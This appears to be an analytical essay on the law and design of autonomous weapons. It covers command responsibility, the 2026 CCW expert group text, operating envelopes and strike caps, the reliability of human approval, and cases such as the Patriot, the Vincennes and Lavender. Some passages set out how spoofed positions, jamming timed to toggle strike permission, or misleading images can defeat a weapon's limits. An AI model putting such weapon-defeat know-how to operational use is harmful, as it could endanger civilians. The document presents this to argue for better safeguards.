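The difference is one of degree, as the ICRC largely accepts. It told the expert group that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A commander using a munition that searches one hilltop for ten minutes might know as much as the gunner does. The argument from proportionality therefore supports limits on area and time better than a ban on every autonomous weapon, but it does not establish what those limits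 should be. Participants in a workshop described by SIPRI (2023) widely agreed that the law allows only limited reliance on autonomous weapons, but disagreed about the limits.

### Command responsibility and the bus

A second worry is that a machine could kill civilians unlawfully and nobody would be held responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, said that some see a legal gap because humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

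Command responsibility seems the obvious way to fill the gap. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes her forces commit. Prosecutors must show that she had effective control over those forces, that she knew or should have known they were committing or about to commit the crimes, and that she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop or punish them. Additional Protocol I has a similar rule for superiors who had information that should have led them to expect a breach.

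A commander whose enemy moves troops in hired buses might activate a munition that searches a certain road for buses of the model they use. Three hours later, it could hit one that has gone back to carrying schoolchildren.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. The munition cannot commit one, because it has no criminal intent and no court can try it. Unless a programmer or an operator acted criminally, the commander had no crime to prevent, and the doctrine does not apply.

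Prosecutors could charge her with an unlawful attack of her own. But the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and she meant to hit soldiers. A court could convict her if she knew that the buses had all returned to civilian routes, but probably not if she merely took a 5% risk that they had. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A court that followed it might convict her if she had ignored a serious warning.

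Her position would change if munitions of the same type had already hit two civilian buses that week and she had read the reports, because she could no longer claim ignorance. If her subordinates then launched another, criminally disregarding the risk, command responsibility could apply to her as well. The doctrine therefore works better against repeated errors than against a first one.

The gap is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. It concerns only the criminal guilt of individuals, and the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) also cites legal scholars' proposals to close the gap through a form of commander liability for autonomous weapons and through "war torts", under which states would pay for harm without proof of a crime.

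A pilot who honestly mistakes a civilian bus for a troop carrier usually commits no crime either, so deaths that look unlawful but have no culprit are not unique to machines. But investigators can ask the pilot what he saw and decide whether he was careless. With the munition, there may be several faults, each too small to punish, such as one person labelling the training pictures badly, another setting the threshold for a match too low, and a third allowing three hours when one would have been enough.

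A treaty could help by turning such choices into duties that somebody can check. If it capped a search at one hour and the commander had set three, the breach would be on record. States would still have to make that breach an offence in their own law. A commander who kept to the cap might also hit the same bus without breaking any rule. The ICRC's restriction on targets would help more in this case, because it would bar her from using an autonomous weapon against buses at all.

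### The freedom not to use lawful force

Both arguments would be much weaker if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers do. Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa accept, for the sake of argument, that machines might, but they still object to fully autonomous weapons.

Shany and Shereshevsky start from the fact that humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A sniper who sees an enemy conscript washing his shirt may lawfully shoot him or leave him alone. They regard this freedom to hold back as fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. An autonomous weapon, they argue, systematically applies force to the full extent the law allows. Using one may therefore conflict with the law's humanitarian purpose even if every strike is lawful.

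A comparison of legal compliance leaves out the people whom soldiers could lawfully kill but choose to spare. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers meet 100 enemy fighters whom they may lawfully kill. They spare 15 and kill four civilians by mistake. A machine in the same situation kills all 100 fighters and one civilian. The machine has the better legal record, but it kills 101 people, while the soldiers kill 89. If the soldiers spare only two fighters, they kill 102 people, and the machine has both the better legal record and the lower death toll. How often soldiers hold back is an empirical question. However, Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on the dignity of the choice, not on the number of survivors.

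Shany and Shereshevsky are more cautious about whether the law already protects this choice. They find some support for a requirement of meaningful human control in the general principles of humanitarian law, and more in human rights law. Humanitarian law normally takes priority in war because it is the more specialised body of law. But they suggest that human rights law might count as the more specialised body for concerns that the drafters of humanitarian law did not anticipate, such as machines deciding to kill.

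An engineer might reply that an army could program its weapons never to attack soldiers who are retreating or asleep. The weapons would then spare more people than the law requires, and do so more consistently than a tired platoon. This seems to be the best answer to the claim that machines must use all the force the law permits. But such a rule cannot reproduce a decision about the particular man with the shirt, made by someone who sees him. Whether that matters depends on what one values in mercy. Soldiers may also use their discretion to spare people who resemble them and shoot people who do not.

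The argument is strongest for weapons that target people and weak for a gun that shoots down missiles, where there is no one to spare. It therefore supports the proposed ban on targeting people much better than it supports limits on weapons that attack radars. Artillery is a harder problem for Shany and Shereshevsky's view, because an officer who shells a trench also doesn't choose to spare any particular person. But he can decide to stop shelling, which is one reason to insist that people be able to deactivate a weapon after launch.

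### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The CCW expert group spent three years drafting "elements" of a possible instrument, under a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be binding. It adopted them by consensus early on 5 September 2026, at the end of a session dated 4 September.

In den Bosch summarised the result for the preparatory meeting a week later. According to the United Nations transcript, the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and they specify how people exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Other measures cover responsibility and accountability.

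The elements also describe which weapons they cover. On the last evening, according to the UN transcript, the chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A weapon that could select and engage targets by itself would therefore count even if its crew always approved the strikes. Much like the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, the description excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, but includes attacks on a whole category of targets.

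The order of the words "human judgement and control" caused a long argument. Israel said the phrase could suggest continuous human control over a running system, and supported "control and human judgement" instead. It said people may exercise judgement through design, operating parameters and the decision to activate the system. The United Kingdom also favoured the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. The new order prevailed, which makes it easier to argue that a timer or a geographic boundary in the software is itself a form of control.

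Delegations disagreed just as much about how binding the measures were. Bangladesh complained in the debate that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could turn essential safeguards into options. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, while the ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary, even if their details varied from case to case. Its delegate also pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time. An army could therefore read it as permitting either a ten-minute search of one hill or a nine-hour search of a province, as long as it judged the effects lawful.

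One proposal in the same debate would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected that a crew defending against missiles has only seconds and could not intervene meaningfully. The objection is sound for air defence but has little bearing on a munition that circles for hours, and a rule could treat the two differently.

Much of the text became weaker in the final week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The adopted version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or design and development. Human Rights Watch also says the adopted version refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred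 to international law more broadly. The chair's summary is slightly broader, but on either reading the text gives little support to Shany and Shereshevsky's argument based on human rights law.

The loss of traceability also makes it harder to assign responsibility. After the strike on the bus, investigators would need a record of what the munition detected, what parameters the commander set and which version of the software was running. Without that record, they would struggle to establish what the commander knew.

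The chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing. An earlier version of that paragraph, in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), asked states not to make, acquire or transfer systems that cannot be used lawfully. The chair explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations.

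Even the wording that remained means different things to the states that accepted it. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control. Russia said a week later that human control is important, but that each state should decide its forms and methods. A government can therefore endorse the elements without changing anything about its weapons.

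Critics of a treaty have also long complained that nobody has agreed how to measure whether control is "meaningful", the campaigners' term. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that consensus on the term has been elusive. Supporters can answer that humanitarian law already relies on words without a measure, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. But armies and courts have had decades to work out what those words mean in practice, and a new term would start with very little practice behind it.

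A treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by setting limits that an inspector can check without judging whether human control is meaningful. The inspector could test whether a person's presence triggers the weapon, whether the weapon switches off after the set time, and whether its target list contains only military equipment. States have found it hard to agree on such rules. The July draft contained no ban on targeting people, and the earlier drafts' restriction to military objectives by nature had already been removed.

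## The view that limits should be built into the system

People who want limits built into the machine also favor bounds that an inspector can test. They want the software to enforce these bounds, so that no order given after an attack begins can make it exceed them.

Support for such bounds predates the 2026 text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group said in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may engage and the duration and scope of its operations. The fullest account is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint SIPRI and ICRC study by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020). It describes three kinds of control: bounds on the weapon, control of its surroundings (such as a fence or a zone closed to shipping) and supervision by people who can intervene. Boulanin and colleagues support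 the design view only in part, because they expect most uses to need all three and advise states to write rules about human duties rather than technological fixes.

Supervision takes a lot of people, though. The study cites researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for safe staffing, which is one person per vehicle, one per payload, and a safety officer. If a warhead counts as a payload, one armed drone needs three people and a swarm of 20 needs 41. Armies that buy swarms to save soldiers are unlikely to assign that many people, so in practice it matters what the software can do when few people are watching.

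### The operating envelope as a rule

Suppose the sensors report an object of type *y* at place *x*, at time *t* after activation, when the weapon has already made *k* strikes. The recognition software gives the match a confidence score *c*. An operating envelope lets the weapon strike only if

*y* ∈ *Y*, *x* ∈ *A*, *t* ≤ *T*, *k* < *N* and *c* ≥ *θ*.

Here *Y* is the list of permitted target types, *A* the permitted area, *T* the time limit, *N* the cap on strikes and *θ* the lowest acceptable score. If any condition fails, the weapon may not strike.

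| Bound | Who would usually set it | How an error can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Engineers build the profiles and a commander picks from them | A farm truck carrying a long pipe matches the profile of a rocket launcher |
| Place | The commander, when planning the mission | False satellite signals put the weapon three kilometres from where it computes itself to be |
| Time | The commander, within the limits of fuel or battery | False signals set back a clock that takes its time from satellites |
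| Number of strikes | The commander, within the number of warheads | Drones in a swarm lose contact and each counts only its own strikes |
| Confidence | Engineers, from test results that reviewers accept | A misleading image produces a high score |

Planners can add schools and hospitals to a no-strike list, as Boulanin and colleagues suggest, but a false position shifts every entry on that list by the same three kilometres. The confidence score is a weak check on the target type because the software computes both from the same picture. The time limit is harder to defeat with false data, and it also limits how much the scene can change after the commander last looked at it.

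The target list would not be sufficient even with perfect sensors, because an object such as the hired bus can lose or regain legal protection without changing in any way the sensors could detect. Boulanin and colleagues therefore do not accept technical profiles alone as an adequate safeguard.

*Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis by Hughes (2020), divides such choices among four "layers of control". Political leaders decide whether to fight with autonomous weapons, reviewers approve them for particular situations, developers determine how they recognise targets and civilians, and users decide how to employ them in an attack. A sensible design would let each layer tighten the limits it receives but never loosen them. If reviewers approved a munition for searches of up to two hours, a commander could choose 30 minutes but not three hours.

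### How the bounds change the number of mistakes

The following numbers are invented. A munition searches for rocket launchers in an area where three civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour. It examines each of them once and has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a launcher. The expected number of mistakes is the density of traffic times the area, the time and the error rate:

- 10 square kilometres for 2 hours: 3 × 10 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.6 mistakes
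- 2 square kilometres for half an hour: 3 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03 mistakes

The smaller envelope cuts the expected number of mistakes by a factor of 20 with the same classifier. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one falls from about 45% to 3%.

The envelope also changes how much a commander can trust a match. Suppose one real launcher is present and the munition recognises it 90% of the time. In the large envelope, she should expect 0.9 correct matches and 0.6 false ones, so 40% of the matches are civilian vehicles, even though the classifier misidentifies only 1 civilian vehicle in 100. In the small envelope, about 3% of the matches are false.

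That comparison assumes the launcher is inside the small envelope. If the commander has no idea where it is and orders 20 small searches to cover the same ground for the same time, the expected number of mistakes is again 0.6. Much of the benefit comes from knowing where to search, or from somebody checking the results of each search before ordering the next.

The same calculation shows why the SIPRI and ICRC study combines different kinds of control. Closing a road reduces the density of civilian traffic, which no setting in the weapon can do. A supervisor can stop some false matches from becoming strikes. Traffic density is usually the number the commander knows least about, and it can change within an hour if a market opens or people flee a nearby village.

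### A cap on strikes and errors that come together

If mistakes are rare and independent, a cap on strikes adds little. In the large envelope, with plenty of warheads and no real launchers present, a cap of two lowers the expected number of wrongful strikes only from 0.6 to 0.57, because a third mistake is already unlikely. A cap of one lowers it to 0.45.

But software errors often have a common cause. Suppose instead that the classifier makes no mistakes in 99 districts out of 100 but misidentifies every civilian vehicle as a target in the last one, where farmers carry irrigation pipes on their trucks. The average error rate is still 1%, and the expected number of mistakes per search is still 0.6. But all the mistakes now occur in one district, where the weapon attacks all 60 vehicles that pass during a search, if it has enough warheads. A cap of two reduces the expected number of wrongful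 strikes per search from 0.6 to 0.02 and the worst case from 60 to two.

Testing may not reveal the problem beforehand. An error rate below one in a thousand could be supported by 3,000 error-free trials, but if engineers ran them all in the 99 easy districts, the results would not show how often the system fails elsewhere.

A cap also has to cover the whole operation. If an army sends 30 munitions with the same classifier into the bad district, each with its own cap of two, they can still hit 60 vehicles. Once the operation reaches its cap, all strikes must stop until a person has looked at the results. Drones that may lose contact cannot rely on a shared count, so the commander would have to divide the allowance before launch, for instance by giving only two of them permission to strike.

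If the program that acts against attacking computers were limited to five outside computers in the first hour, a systematic mistake would cause a few complaints rather than a mass incident, but most of a large attack would go unanswered.

### Permissions that shrink by themselves

An envelope's conditions can fail and recover many times during a flight. In an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, independent researcher Burak Oktenli examines what should then happen to the permission state, the set of actions the software is allowed to take at a given moment.

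Suppose that software withdraws a munition's permission to strike when interference makes its position unreliable, and restores permission as soon as it receives a reliable position. An enemy who jams for nine seconds in every ten can then switch the permission on and off six times a minute, and can time the jamming so that permission is on when a decoy is in view. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". Engineers solve a similar problem in thermostats by making the heating switch on and off at different temperatures.

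His principle is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The system should lose the permission as soon as a condition fails. To restore it, he would accept evidence that stays good for long enough, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination that suits the mission.

A stricter version lets permissions narrow automatically but requires new human authorisation to widen them. If *P*(*t*) is the permission state at time *t*, then *P*(*t*₂) must lie within *P*(*t*₁) whenever *t*₂ is later than *t*₁, unless an authorised person has widened it in between. This rule is easier to test than Oktenli's because any sequence of sensor readings that restores a lost permission on its own is a fault, so testers do not have to decide how many seconds of good data are enough.

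The strict rule has to allow for planned steps. A munition may be allowed to search on its way but strike only inside its area. It then gains permission to strike when it arrives, without further human action. A commander can authorise that step before launch, but the authorisation should apply only once. If the munition later loses permission because its position became doubtful, a new reading that puts it inside the area should not be enough to restore that permission.

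Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence behind it. If the target track, the position or the version of the recognition model changes before the strike, the permission should lapse. Otherwise a munition could lock on to a launcher, lose it behind a wood, pick up a tractor on the far side and attack it under the permission given for the launcher.

One objection is that an enemy could protect an area by jamming it. Under the strict rule, one second of interference could disarm a munition for the rest of its flight if its operator can no longer reach it. Oktenli replies that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose grounds no longer hold. It may still navigate, observe, follow a target or return, and it may keep permission to strike some kinds of target that several of its own sensors can confirm. He adds that leaving full permission in place would not defeat the jamming,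 since the weapon would still be acting on bad data. He is right, but an army that accepts his rule still gives up some strikes in jammed areas. He concedes that a short-range defence under massed attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition circling near civilians.

In December 2025, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts discussed a draft containing a weaker form of this idea. The draft asked states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. Unlike a rule that allows a system only to narrow its own limits, this wording covers changes in either direction, so it could stop a weapon from halving its search area as well as from doubling it. The word "significantly" also leaves room for many small extensions.

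### Control graded by type of weapon

An envelope does not determine which weapons also need a person's choice or approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, propose deciding this with "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the mission, its location and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

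| Level | Who does what | Where the proposal accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Targets that people have mapped in advance; places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks while a person can override it | Purely defensive systems, such as Phalanx |
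| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

L1 and L2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on each exception. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of L1 or L2. A munition that circles for hours with an image classifier would therefore need a person to choose each target, however carefully its commander had defined the area where it could operate.

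Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons because a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would outlaw missile defences that few people object to. They also find the Dutch government's approach, which located human control at the planning stage, too permissive. Control at that stage might work for a strike on a known bunker, but it lets a weapon pursue targets that turn up later among civilians.

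They also deny that "boxed autonomy", meaning freedom within limits of space and time, is enough by itself. They make an exception for a box so tight that people can reliably trace every targeting decision to the operator. For example, they regard the decisions as the officer's when she fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They would not extend the exception to the British Brimstone missile in a mode that searches a "kill box" for valid targets, though they admit the case is borderline. Brimstone cannot loiter, so an operator must already believe that there are targets in the box or waste the missile, but the missile still selects which object to attack.

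An earlier version of the Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification, and the missile gained laser guidance that let a person select the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that even the users of such weapons dispute whether limited autonomy in attack is acceptable. The case shows that one air force found it unacceptable in one campaign, but it is poor evidence of what the law requires, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law for political reasons.

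The SIPRI and ICRC study is more permissive. It allows that a weapon aimed only at objects might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if limits on the weapon and control of its surroundings give enough certainty that no protected person is at risk. In the invented example, a search with 0.03 expected mistakes might satisfy Boulanin and colleagues if the commander also knew the ground well. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object, because a lower error rate only reduces mistakes, and they also want human control to secure accountability and to keep decisions about people's lives and property with a moral agent.

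### Instructions recorded in advance

Whichever level applies, someone has to choose the limits and be able to explain them afterwards. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system. This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

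Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the document. It would describe the system, the conditions it is meant for, the missions and parameters the commander authorises, the legal framework, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibility from the commander's and cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the system must keep.

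Devitt cares more about the preparation than the form. The commander would work with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators in simulation. They would slow the simulation down for a system that reacts in milliseconds, so that people could follow each choice, and speed it up for an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the facts cannot take full moral responsibility for what she signs, just as a patient's directive carries less weight if doctors misled her.

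Such a record would help investigators in the case of the bus that had gone back to carrying schoolchildren. They could see that the commander authorised a three-hour search, what she knew about the bus timetable and whether anyone had warned her. The record would make it harder for everyone involved to claim that someone else had set the limit, though it would not prevent the strike.

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that patients did not foresee when they signed. She warns armed forces to take this evidence seriously. She responds that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind or depart from its authorised actions.

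That is only a partial answer, because patients' instructions fail mostly when events differ from what they imagined, and a machine that follows outdated instructions exactly does not solve this problem. A directive therefore needs a safe default for situations it does not cover, such as withdrawing permission to strike. The medical analogy is also weak on consent, since a patient accepts risks to herself, while a commander accepts them mainly for people on the ground who have not consented. Devitt notes that commanders do face legal liability and lasting moral distress, but these differ from the risks faced by people in the search area.

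### Updates, new surroundings and empty boxes

A technician can change a software limit from two hours to nine without altering the munition's appearance. Engineers can make this harder by keeping the envelope separate from the recognition model, so that updating the model cannot change it, and by requiring two people to sign any change. They can also use physical limits, such as a small battery, as the makers of self-deactivating mines do. The December draft asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

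These safeguards protect well against a tired crew, a hurried officer or a faulty update, but much less against a government that has decided to loosen the limits, because the government employs the people who sign off. The change to Brimstone brought a person into the decision, but the government could use another urgent requirement to take that person out.

A more technical weakness is that confidence scores can be unreliable. A score of 95% is useful if about 95 in 100 matches with that score are correct. Engineers can check this in the conditions they tested, but it may not hold in snow, in smoke or in a country with different trucks. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that, in tests, deliberately altered inputs have caused trained systems to make mistakes a person would easily avoid. Raising the threshold does not help if the software also gives high scores to its wrong answers.

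One remedy is to require two sensors to agree. If a camera and a heat sensor each err 1% of the time and err independently, both are wrong about the same vehicle once in 10,000 cases, and the large envelope in the example produces 0.006 expected mistakes instead of 0.6. But if a hot engine and a load of pipes fool both sensors, the figure stays at 0.6. Engineers therefore have to test the pair together in the kind of place where the army will use it. Without such tests, the bounds on area, time and strikes are more dependable than the score, because they limit the damage even when the classifier is wrong.

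Commanders may object that bounds this tight make the weapon useless. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour crosses a square of two square kilometres in about two minutes. Unless its reported position is very recent, the munition will spend half an hour searching an area the launcher has left, while the launcher fires from somewhere else. The small envelope suits parked vehicles, fixed radars and targets that another drone is already following. For other targets, a commander can issue a new envelope when new information arrives, if she can still communicate with the munition. If she doesn't know where the launcher is, she may have to send a drone that only looks for it, and accept that the launcher may fire again in the meantime.

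## Whether a human approval step limits anything

Even well-drawn limits on an autonomous weapon leave room for some mistakes, and the usual proposal for catching them is to have a person approve every strike. Elliot Winter, who teaches international law at Newcastle University, argues in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* that the safest option is always to keep an autonomous weapon under an operator's direct control. He cites Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, who want systems that require human input at specific steps of an attack. Companies that sell targeting software offer the same reassurance. According to MyJoyOnline, the UK head of Palantir, an American company that supplies such software to the Pentagon, said, "There's always a human in the loop."

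Sceptics doubt that requiring a person's approval limits a weapon much. If the operator sees only what the software shows her and has a few seconds to decide, her approval may be a formality that slows the weapon slightly and gives investigators someone to blame.

A human approval step makes strikes more accurate only if the reviewer is more likely to refuse a wrong strike than a right one. To do this, she needs time to review the strike, information that doesn't come from the software she is checking, the power to stop the strike, and superiors who won't punish her for refusing.

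### Thirty threats in a minute

If 30 apparent threats approach a base within 60 seconds and reviewing one properly takes 20 seconds, one operator can review only three. What happens to the other 27 depends on a setting chosen beforehand. If the system holds fire until she approves, all 27 get through, and if it fires unless she objects, it fires at 27 objects that nobody has examined. If one of the 30 is an airliner and she has no information about which to review first, there is a 90% chance that it is among those 27.

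She could also approve all 30, spending two seconds on each. The record would then show 30 human approvals, and it would look the same as a careful crew's unless it included how long she spent on each.

The base could review every object if it had ten operators and a way to divide the work among them instantly. One review could also cover a whole group, for instance if all 30 objects came from the same launch site on the same course, but a mistake would then affect the whole group. Alternatively, the software could send the operator only the three most doubtful cases. That works if the software can tell which cases are doubtful, but confidence scores are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

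Proposals for binding rules rarely say how much time is enough for human review. Winter cites a survey of the debate by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, who found writers asking for anything from "timely intervention" to "sufficient time for deliberation". In a planned strike on a building, reviewers usually run short of time because somebody set a deadline or assigned too few of them.

### Ten wrong targets in a hundred

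Time is only useful if the reviewer can find something out. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. Four invented reviewers might deal with them like this:

| Reviewer | Wrong targets refused | Right targets refused | Wrong strikes left | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 9 | 10% |
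| Is rushed but has her own information | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 5 | 6% |
| Has time and her own information | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 2 | 2% |

A reviewer who refuses ten strikes at random does not make the remaining strikes more accurate. An army that reports only how many proposals its officers reject has therefore not shown that they catch errors.

If software proposes *N* strikes with an error rate *e*, and a reviewer catches a share *r* of the errors, *N* × *e* × (1 − *r*) wrong strikes still go ahead. Software that speeds up targeting raises *N* and may also lower *r*. If an army goes from 100 proposals to 1,000 with the same 10% error rate, and the rush cuts the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the number of wrong strikes rises from two to 50, even though a person still approves every strike.

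Adding reviewers, like adding sensors, helps only if their errors are independent. If two reviewers consult the same outdated file, the second will miss the same errors as the first.

A penalty for refusing also lowers *r*, even for a reviewer who sees the problem. Suppose she counts a missed target as one unit of harm and a wrongful strike as four. She should then refuse whenever she thinks the chance of error is above 20%. If refusing also gets her into trouble with her superiors, and she counts that as two units, she will refuse only above 60%. She would then approve a strike on a target that she thinks has a 50% chance of being a school. The counter-drone order of September 2026, which requires officials to explain refusals and has those refusals recorded as a risk, puts similar pressure on people who approve equipment. Commanders could easily create the same pressure on people who approve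 strikes.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which should recognise friendly aircraft by a coded radio reply. But they describe a cascade of both human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

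The British defence ministry's inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and much less on spotting false alarms. A person took the last step before the launch, but had little time, no separate view of the aircraft and little practice in doubting the display.

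On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, and he authorised firing on it about seven minutes after it took off. The Navy's investigators thought that stress had led the crew to misread their data and fit it to the attack they expected.

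The Vincennes case is weak evidence against human approval as a check on software, because the crew made the mistaken identification themselves and were not reviewing an automated proposal. People who favour automation often cite the case, with some justice, since a machine that followed its own data would have had better grounds to hold fire. The case does show that stress can make a person wrong even when the correct information is on a screen in front of her, so an approval rule cannot assume that reviewers notice what the system displays.

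### The dispute over Lavender

Much of the recent argument concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described it in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). They relied on six unnamed intelligence officers (The Washington Times, 2024) and reported that the program had identified 37,000 potential targets (Nover, *Israel's lethal AI*).

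The officers said that early in the war the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to check the raw intelligence thoroughly. One called the human role a "rubber stamp". He said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, although the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases (Longreads, 2024).

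At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those names would be wrong. That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. A check on the target's sex can catch only errors where the system has picked out a woman. It would miss a man with a loose connection to an armed group, which is the kind of mistake the officers described. It would also miss an error the Palestinian delegation warned the Geneva expert group about in 2023, in which a system associates all men of military age with combatants.

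The Israeli army disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions, The Conversation reports.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software assembles information and a person then reviews it. They differ over the quality of that review, but both could be accurate, because the army's reply describes what officers must do and the officers describe what happened in practice. The rules may demand an independent examination that some officers, working through a long list during a war, reduced to 20 seconds.

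Six anonymous sources cannot establish how common this was, and the 20-second figure comes from one man's description of his own work. The army could answer the question with records of how long its analysts spent on each name and how many names they removed.

### How often people defer to a machine

Reviewers perform worse when they rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. They also perform worse when they make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because a machine gave it.

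Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias in 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had either seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

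Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and use of AI. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, arguing that people with a moderate background know enough to trust the technology but not enough to know where it fails.

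If reviewers gave way to the software on a quarter of the wrong targets they would otherwise have caught, the careful reviewer in the table would catch six instead of eight, and wrong strikes would double from two to four. The experiment doesn't quite justify that calculation, because its main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The measure also includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so people who were contradicted probably gave way more than 23% of the time.

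It is also unclear how much of the switching was a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and chance alone would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser said to have been extensively tested. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and have no reason to behave differently. But a trained crew should do much better than chance, and so should have more reason to trust its own judgement.

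Participants deferred to human advisers as well as to AI. They switched more often for the human analyst when both advisers were described as extensively tested, and more often for the AI only when both were described as still in testing. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser, which would remain if an army replaced its targeting software with a confident intelligence officer.

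### AI-supported targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Senior American officials said the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence on one screen.

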